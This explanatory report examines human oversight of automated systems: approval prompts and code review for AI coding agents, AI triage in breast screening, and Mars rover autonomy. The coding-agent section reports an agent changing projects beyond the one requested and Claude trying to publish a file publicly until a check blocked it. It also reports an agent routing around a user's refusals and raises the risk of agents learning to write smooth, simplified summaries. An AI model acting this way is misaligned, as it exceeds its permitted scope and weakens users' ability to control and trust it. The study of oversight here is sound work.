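Agents that asked permission only before irreversible actions would produce few prompts. In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public programming interface appeared irreversible. However, whether a command can be undone can depend on the computer it runs on. Salerno and colleagues found that developers rely on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, and they suggest that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. Publishing a private file can't be reliably undone, even though it changes nothing on the computer.

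Scope rules are easier to enforce, because the harness can confine the agent to one folder or to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. More than 80% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant permission under such limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The agent may also have more access than the task needs. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others.

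The third rule depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of guessing. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

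This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude stopped at the right moments. An agent that confidently misunderstands the task will not ask. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to interrupt someone when little is at stake. An agent that can't decide between two names for a temporary file should pick one, but it should always ask if it is unsure which of two databases to delete.

Combining the rules therefore makes sense. Anthropic's auto mode checks both reversibility and scope. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user may then make better decisions than the testers did, because the series of blocks serves as a warning.

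Other systems offer more than a yes-or-no choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon tool that lets a person confirm an action or change its details before it runs. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Letting users write the rules themselves can be less effective than asking them to approve each action. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. As a result, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had no rules and were asked to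 approve each action.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about denying several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Finding an alternative is helpful if the user objected only to a particular command, but it overrules them if they objected to the command's purpose. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should let users say which they mean.

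### Reviewing the finished code

When an agent finishes, it usually submits a "pull request", a set of proposed changes that someone can inspect before they enter the main version of the software. This review is asynchronous, but it can still prevent harm because faulty code doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it. However, rejecting the changes doesn't undo commands the agent ran while working, such as one that deleted a database.

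Software is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because people can run the code, test it and compare it with the old version. Agents can do some of that checking. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from inspecting the work personally to relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, about 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 39% said they use another tool or agent to check them.

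Passing tests show only that the code does what the tests cover, and the same agent may have written both. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of pull requests that people wrote with AI. Project teams merged these faster than purely human ones and left fewer comments and reviews. Reviewers may have been less careful, or the changes may have been simpler. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing the effect of a three-hour deadline.

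Removing approval prompts may also add to reviewers' work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase. If a team of reviewers receives 25% more pull requests and has no extra time, it has 20% less time for each one.

### Whether supervising agents weakens supervisors

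Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who stops writing code gets less practice at the reasoning needed to judge it, and a newcomer may never learn that reasoning. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

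Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their responses could favour agents that write smooth, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

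Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the claim that approval becomes a habit within a single session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker and relies more on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use, including one of people writing essays. Nobody has yet followed developers for years to see whether those who use agents become worse at finding faults in code.

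Mitchell and colleagues address a possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work unfolds. They agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, are necessary, but don't accept that these will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a tired person may not read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip or only partly read an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

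A third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Anthropic's results suggest a narrower version of it, since an automatic check already does much better than people at stopping clearly dangerous commands. But the check can't determine what the user wanted, and somebody still has to decide what it should block.

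Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose more than approval prompts. Developers could require explicit confirmation before consequential steps, let the agent work freely within set limits, and group related changes so that a person can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly work without AI, and assign reviews to someone who does not benefit from approving the work. Anthropic likewise advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. However, it puts more trust in experienced users' ability to monitor an agent and step in, an ability that Mitchell and colleagues expect to decline.

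Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether their staff catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The share caught estimates d for people working on their own projects, and an employer could respond to a falling score with a break or retraining. The researchers warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff instead of to improve the review.

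## Breast screening with selective human reading

Some breast screening programmes now use software to decide how many doctors examine each scan. The software directs people's attention, much as a coding agent does when it asks a person about only its riskiest commands. Researchers in Sweden have tested this approach to screening on more than 100,000 women.

Screening programmes invite women without known breast cancer for regular breast X-rays, called mammograms. Specialist doctors called radiologists read the images later, so the work is asynchronous. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. The radiologists either clear the scan or recall the woman for more tests.

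Most scans show no cancer, so the second reading rarely changes the result. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes about 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

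### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, recruited women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading worked like this:

1. A commercial program, Transpara, gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
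2. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images. If the score was 8 or more, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist cleared the scan, recalled the woman or asked for a consensus meeting. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

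The radiologists had a participatory role, because no woman got a result until at least one of them had read her scan. If the program could not score a scan, two radiologists read it.

### What the trial found

The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, over at least two years of follow-up.

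| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

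Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Detections of the lowest grade of in-situ cancer in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment, did not increase. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade.

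The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening finds. It was 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the gap. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused symptoms. The trial covered a single round of screening, so it cannot show how many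 would have been found later and how many would never have caused symptoms.

### What randomisation adds

A large German study shows why random assignment matters. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with AI support and 201,079 women whose radiologists had not used it. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and the two sets of scans differed. The software classed 59% of scans in the AI group as normal, and 53% of scans in the other group.

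In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group and found 8% more cancers. After the researchers adjusted for the mix of scans and for which radiologists read them, the recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI and the detection rate 17.6% higher. The adjustment may well be right, and a test showed little remaining bias. But the adjustment reversed the result for recalls, and it may not have removed differences that nobody measured.

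In MASAI, neither the women nor their doctors chose who went into which group, so the groups should differ only by chance, and the confidence intervals show how much chance could have affected the results. This is especially useful for interval cancers, because the two groups should have started with about the same number of hidden tumours. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to work on, so a difference in skill between teams can't explain the result.

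The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, however, so it can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of one or two readers. The radiologists also knew which group each scan came from. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced staff, so other programmes may get different results.

### An example with 10,000 scans

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and, as in MASAI, 7.2% of the scans get the top score. About 3.7% of cases go to a consensus meeting under double reading and 3.8% under AI-supported reading. Each meeting counts as two more readings.

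| | Two readers for every scan | Two readers for high-risk scans only |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Second readings | 10,000 | 720 |
| Readings at consensus meetings | 740 | 760 |
| Total | 20,740 | 11,480 |

The programme saves 9,260 readings, or about 45%. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, that is 185 hours of a radiologist's time.

The saving depends on how well the score predicts cancer. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group (85%) were in the 7% of scans with the top score. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with that score. Among scans that scored 1 to 7, about three-quarters of the total, they found about one for every 5,000.

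### What a wrongly low score costs

When a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two. Suppose each radiologist would notice the tumour 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two readers would both miss it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), but a single reader would miss it in 20%. The low score may also make that reader less alert. If their chance of noticing the tumour fell to 60%, they would miss it in 40% of cases, ten times as often as two readers would. In practice, a second reader helps less than this, because a tumour that is hard for one radiologist to see is often hard for the other.

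If the reader misses the cancer, the woman gets a normal result and is next invited 18 months to two years later. She may notice a lump in the meantime, or may already have mentioned one at the screening. In the interim analysis, about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms they had reported.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past scans from Norway, reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Double reading finds about 50 cancers in 10,000 women. At that rate, six or seven of them would get a lower score and only one reader.

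That reader could still see most of these cancers. The pooled figure of 0.44 per 1,000 implies that about 9% of the cancers found under double reading depend on the second reader. If that share also applies to cancers with low scores, the programme would lose about 0.6 cancers per 10,000 women. Even if single readers missed half of the low-scoring cancers, it would lose about three per 10,000. MASAI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women with AI than without, after any such losses. The arrangement therefore looks better overall, although different women gain and lose from it.

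A better program would not necessarily catch more interval cancers, which cause the most concern. In the Norwegian study, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but still to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Other ways to divide the work

Software can also take other places in the reading process:

| Arrangement | Who reads the scan | If the software overlooks a cancer |
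|---|---|---|
| The score sets the number of readers | One or two radiologists | One radiologist may still find it, but knows the score is low |
| The software is the second reader | One radiologist, and others if the two disagree | One radiologist may still find it |
| The software flags scans that a radiologist has passed | Two radiologists | Either radiologist may still find it |
| The software clears low-risk scans | Nobody reads the low-risk scans | Nobody finds it at that screening |

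#### Software as the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, one radiologist with AI did as well as two radiologists and caused fewer false positives, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But when the radiologist and the software disagree, someone has to settle the case, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) included that step. Using past scans of 50,000 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), 22 readers decided the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI was not meaningfully worse than using two people, within a margin of 5%.

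Because the scans were old, none of these decisions affected a patient, and live use can bring new problems. Kelly, Wilson and Warren simulated replacing the second reader with an automated system and found that it cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When they installed the system in working clinics, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a scan as suspicious, because the new scans differed from the earlier ones.

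A British trial called EDITH will compare the arrangements directly. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a plan to randomise 660,000 women, by clinic day, to double reading, AI as the second reader, or a MASAI-style choice of one or two readers. At least one person will read every scan. The results won't be able to guide staffing for years, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

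#### Software that checks the radiologist

The German study used a "safety net" in which the software checks the radiologist, reversing their usual roles. The radiologist reads the scan first. If they judge it normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows them where to look again, and they can accept or reject the suggestion.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. These diagnoses made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Two people still read every scan, so this arrangement saves much less work than MASAI's.

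#### Software that clears scans alone

Leaving low-risk scans unread reduces reading the most. In MASAI's interim results, radiologists in the AI group read 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers among them, or one for roughly every 100 hours of reading. Clearing those scans automatically would have removed about 66% of the group's readings and missed up to 2.5% of the cancers found.

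Estimates from elsewhere are similar. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans in which AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans their software tagged as normal, the advantage in detection would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%.

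A Spanish team has tested this approach prospectively. cancer.fr (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers were prepared to accept. Extra recalls cause anxiety, lead to more tests and take up some of the time saved.

Automatic clearing also removes a source of feedback. Radiologists who read the low-scoring scans may notice within weeks that a software update has begun to miss cancers. Without those readings, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme could reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the cleared scans. Gommers, the lead researcher on the final MASAI paper, said the trial "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", as quoted in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More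 Cancers During Screening* (2026). In MASAI, a person read every scan, so the trial gives no direct evidence about automatic clearing.

Screening programmes can also use a risk score to decide who gets a more sensitive test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women at high risk of cancer whose mammograms had looked clear. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not.

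### When the software misleads the radiologist

Every arrangement in which people read the scans depends on radiologists disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and hoped this would help, because radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know cancer is unlikely and miss fewer tumours when they know it is likely.

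The trial's results suggest that the radiologists did not simply follow high scores. They recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, and false positives did not rise. The results are less clear on whether low scores led them to overlook cancers. The interval cancer results make a large effect unlikely, but the gains from high scores could hide a small one. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may start to rely too much on AI once studies have shown it to be safe.

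Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

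| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong rating more than half the time.

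The experiment was small, and the figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without a suggestion. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. In practice, a wrong rating doesn't always harm the patient, since two neighbouring ratings can lead to the same tests. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about relying on a single reader who has already seen the score, particularly an inexperienced one. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read scans alone.

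The German safety net shows radiologists an alert only after they commit to a judgement, which may help. They rejected more than half of the alerts. An alert can lead to an unnecessary recall, but it can't persuade radiologists to dismiss a tumour they have already noticed. The same system's "normal" tags might lead them to dismiss one, because they can see the tags before they read the scans. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Some of the difference is sensible, since normal scans are usually easier, but the study can't show how much the tag itself caused.

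### Whether doctors lose skill

Automation bias affects decisions that doctors make with the software's help. Doctors who are used to that help may also become worse without it, as Bainbridge suspected of process operators. The best-known medical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the two fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease.

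Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during some colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

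The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. But the study was observational, and something other than lost skill may have changed between the two periods. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. If AI helps detection, that suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Some doctors may have searched less carefully when no highlights appeared, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

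Nobody has shown a similar decline in breast screening. MASAI was not designed to detect one, and its radiologists kept reading scans without AI for the control group throughout. The advantage of AI-supported reading in cancer detection was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the increase may reflect radiologists learning to work with the software, although chance could also explain it.

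That protection disappears when a programme adopts AI for every scan, as many Swedish regions have begun to do, according to Lund University. Radiologists would also get less practice. One who reads 5,000 scans a year under double reading would read about 2,800 if the programme kept the same staff and screened the same number of women. New radiologists might have fewer chances to learn beside a colleague, because most scans would go to a single experienced reader. A programme could have two radiologists read some scans without AI, to train new staff and to check whether established radiologists still find cancers as well as before.

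## Mars rovers

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed on Mars in February 2021 to study rocks and collect samples. The engineers who drive NASA's Mars rovers work from old pictures. The rovers have to cross ground that nobody has seen up close, and the engineers can't stop them in time if something goes wrong.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Mars is too far away, at about 225 million km on average, for anyone to steer a rover live. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that distance, and about 20 minutes when Mars is on the far side of the Sun. With the longer delay, an operator with a joystick would see a boulder 20 minutes late, and the command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. By then the rover would have driven 60 metres at its usual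 pace of about 90 metres an hour. By comparison, a person driving a taxi from another continent has a delay of about half a second.

The rover isn't in constant contact either. It exchanges most of its data through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which pass overhead only a few times a day. Spaceflight101's *MSL Science Planning & Operations* describes the usual pattern for Curiosity, an older rover that is still working. Commands arrive overnight or early in the morning, and the rover sends back its main results in mid-afternoon.

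### Moving and waiting

Operators can cope with a signal delay by making a small move, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. Suppose a rover has to travel 100 metres in one-metre steps, and each step needs a 20-minute round trip of signals. The operators would spend 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours, waiting for about an hour of driving. With only two exchanges of data a day, the same trip would take 50 days.

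Engineers studied this problem before any rover reached Mars, partly because they expected to operate machines on the Moon. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, had people handle objects with a simple remote gripper while a delay separated their movements from the gripper's. Most of them began to move and wait without instruction. Their times were so regular that Ferrell could predict them from tests without a delay:

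total time ≈ time without delay + number of waits × length of delay

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, used a more capable mechanical arm and confirmed that task time rose in proportion to the number of waits. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg while watching video delayed by 3.5 seconds. The delay most affected the steps that needed precision, such as lining up the peg with the hole. Thomas Sheridan, who later helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, supervised both Ferrell and Black.

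Engineers can't shorten the communication delay between Earth and Mars, so they have to reduce the number of waits. A single 100-metre move needs only one wait, but the rover then has to deal with whatever it meets along the way.

### One planning cycle

Scientists set broad goals weeks or months ahead, but they can't settle the details until they know the rover's condition and what the ground around it looks like, as *Mars Operations* explains. A typical cycle covers one Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth:

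1. In the Martian afternoon, an orbiter relays the rover's latest images and readings. The most urgent are what Thomas, Laubach and colleagues (2019), in *MSL relay coordination and tactical planning*, call "decisional data", which show what the rover has just done.
2. Engineers check the rover's condition. Scientists study its surroundings and choose the next aims, such as drilling into a rock or driving towards a ridge.
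3. Engineers turn these aims into commands and simulate them. Mars Daily reports that planning software warns them if activities clash or need more time, battery power or data storage than the rover has.
4. The team locks the plan, reviews it once more and sends it in time for the next satellite pass. Space Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* describes a planning day of about six hours.
5. The rover carries out the plan alone.
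6. The next afternoon's data show the team what happened, and the cycle starts again.

The team's role is participatory, because the rover doesn't drive without a plan, and asynchronous, because nobody can affect the drive while it is under way. If the rover stops at noon in front of a rock it could easily have gone around, the team finds out that afternoon and can't get new commands to it before the next morning. Each unnecessary stop can therefore waste most of a day, which is a strong reason to let the rover make more of its own choices.

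### What the rover decides

| | People decide beforehand | The rover decides on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Waypoints and areas to avoid | The path between waypoints |
| Observations | Most targets, and criteria for others | Which rock fits the criteria |
| Timetable | Priorities and time windows | When each activity starts |
| Stopping | Limits on tilt, slip and power use | Whether it has reached a limit |

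Planners usually place a drive's waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, and Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, finds a way between them. It builds a height map of the ground from pairs of camera images and compares possible paths across it. In the standard version that *MLNav* (2022) describes, each path is a turn on the spot followed by two three-metre arcs. With 14 options for the turn and 11 for each arc, there are 1,694 possible paths, each reaching about six metres ahead.

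The software ranks these paths and checks the best ones first. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), it estimates the highest and lowest positions each wheel could take on the ground and judges the path by the worst case. If the best paths fail, it has to work through the rest of the list, which takes time.

A height map shows the shape of the ground but not how soft it is. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that wheels can slip or sink even where the shape looks safe. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand and never got out.

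The rover can also choose some of its own scientific targets, which *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes as a way to collect data opportunistically. A program called AEGIS searches the rover's images for rocks that fit criteria set by scientists, then points an instrument at one, so the rover can study the rock before anyone on Earth has seen it.

Since October 2023 Perseverance has been able to adjust its timetable as well. According to JPL (2025), every activity previously had a fixed start time, down to the second. Engineers now give each activity a priority, an expected duration and a window, such as 11.30 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. The rover can respond if an activity ends early or fails, or if the battery performs differently than expected.

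### How far Perseverance drives itself

NASA (2026) announced that Perseverance broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026. It had driven 45.22 km in about five and a half years, while the previous record holder, Opportunity, covered 45.16 km in almost 15 years. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) reports that Perseverance relied on AutoNav for about 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

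A paper by the rover's engineers, quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*, gives a figure similar to the 90% for the share of the distance on which the software evaluated the terrain. The rover didn't choose its own path for all of that distance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 42.3 km of driving that the team had commanded by 11 December 2025. The rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of it and followed the path from Earth exactly for another 23%. On some of that 23%, the software was probably mapping the ground without acting on the map, which would explain the difference between 75% and 90%.

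Perseverance made its longest drive in one sol on 19 June 2025, covering 411.7 metres in about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It was free to choose its path for 403 of those metres. If it had stopped after every metre to wait for a 20-minute round-trip signal, it would have spent about 137 hours waiting. Glare still limits drives towards the Sun, when the rover has to park by mid-afternoon because its cameras can't see the ground well enough.

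Small errors in the rover's estimate of its position also build up over long drives. On a 159-metre drive in February 2026, Perseverance corrected this estimate by itself for the first time in normal operations, by matching its pictures with a map made from orbit. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm.

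### Limits and safe mode

Because nobody can intervene during a drive, people have to set the rover's limits beforehand, a role that Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. Planners mark keep-out zones on the map and set the rover's maximum allowed tilt and wheel slip. They also set a minimum battery charge for the timetable, as JPL explains.

Limits that are too cautious can also hold the rover back. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not drive it over slopes of more than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. Nearly all the crater floor was flatter than that. But in spring 2024 the rover reached steeper, rockier ground and could not use AutoNav for two months. Engineers used simulations to check that they could safely relax some of the limits. Later that year Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees with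 self-driving software.

When the rover reaches a limit during a drive, it stops driving and reports the fault at the next contact. A more serious problem, such as a computer or power fault, can put the whole rover into safe mode. It then abandons its planned activities, keeps only essential systems running and waits for instructions from Earth.

Waiting is a better fallback for a rover than for a car, because a stopped rover won't be hit by traffic. In January 2025 a wildfire near JPL forced the team to suspend operations for 12 days before resuming the mission. But a rover can't always wait. Spirit ran on solar power, and once it was stuck it could not tilt its panels towards the low winter Sun. NASA lost contact with it in 2010. Perseverance has a plutonium power source, so its power supply depends much less on where it stops.

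### Recovering from a fault

In late 2024 Perseverance had trouble crossing a 75-metre stretch of ground near the top of the crater rim. The rover normally measures its progress by photographing the ground as it drives and tracking features such as stones from one picture to the next, a method called visual odometry. It can't rely on counting wheel turns, because wheels also turn when they slip in sand. But this ground was so smooth and uniform that the software often found nothing to track.

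Maimone and colleagues describe what happened over three drives:

| Sol | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1339 | 25 November | The measurements failed repeatedly and the rover stopped. |
| 1342 | Late November | They failed 21 times in 50 metres and the rover stopped again. |
| 1347 | 3 December | The rover continued under a new rule and reached ground with more features after 26 metres. |

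Stopping was sensible given what the rover could measure, because if it had been stuck, turning the wheels further might have dug it in deeper. The people on Earth had more information. They could tell from the earlier drives that the ground was firm, and according to its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned through 20 metres without moving it forward.

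The planners therefore switched off the usual protection for that drive and wrote a looser rule requiring the rover to measure its progress successfully at least once every 20 metres. This let the rover cross the smooth ground but still made it stop before getting into trouble it might not escape. It still needed a limit because nobody could watch the wheels and decide when to stop.

Visual odometry has worked 99.83% of the time over the mission, and 42% of its failures up to December 2025 occurred in this short stretch. Eight sols passed between the first failed drive and the successful one, although a person standing beside the rover could have seen at once that it was moving.

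Other faults need a different route instead of a different limit. A few weeks earlier, Perseverance had kept stopping on a hill where the soil was looser than it looked. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there might be less slippery. After trying several methods, including driving backwards and across the slope, they got the rover there, and it climbed the hill. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, meaning that the rover moved less than six metres for every 100 metres its wheels turned. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there and chose other targets.

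### Drives planned with an AI model

AutoNav moved some decisions from people on Earth to the rover. In December 2025, JPL also tried automating part of the planning that people do before a drive. JPL used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan the routes for two drives.

JPL says the model analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

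The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

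The drivers' changes show that people still contributed to the final plan, although JPL's announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". The successful drives are also weak evidence of how good the model's route was by itself. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths as it went, so AutoNav could have made up for small mistakes in the waypoints. Two drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake, and neither account compares the model's routes with ones people drew for the same ground.

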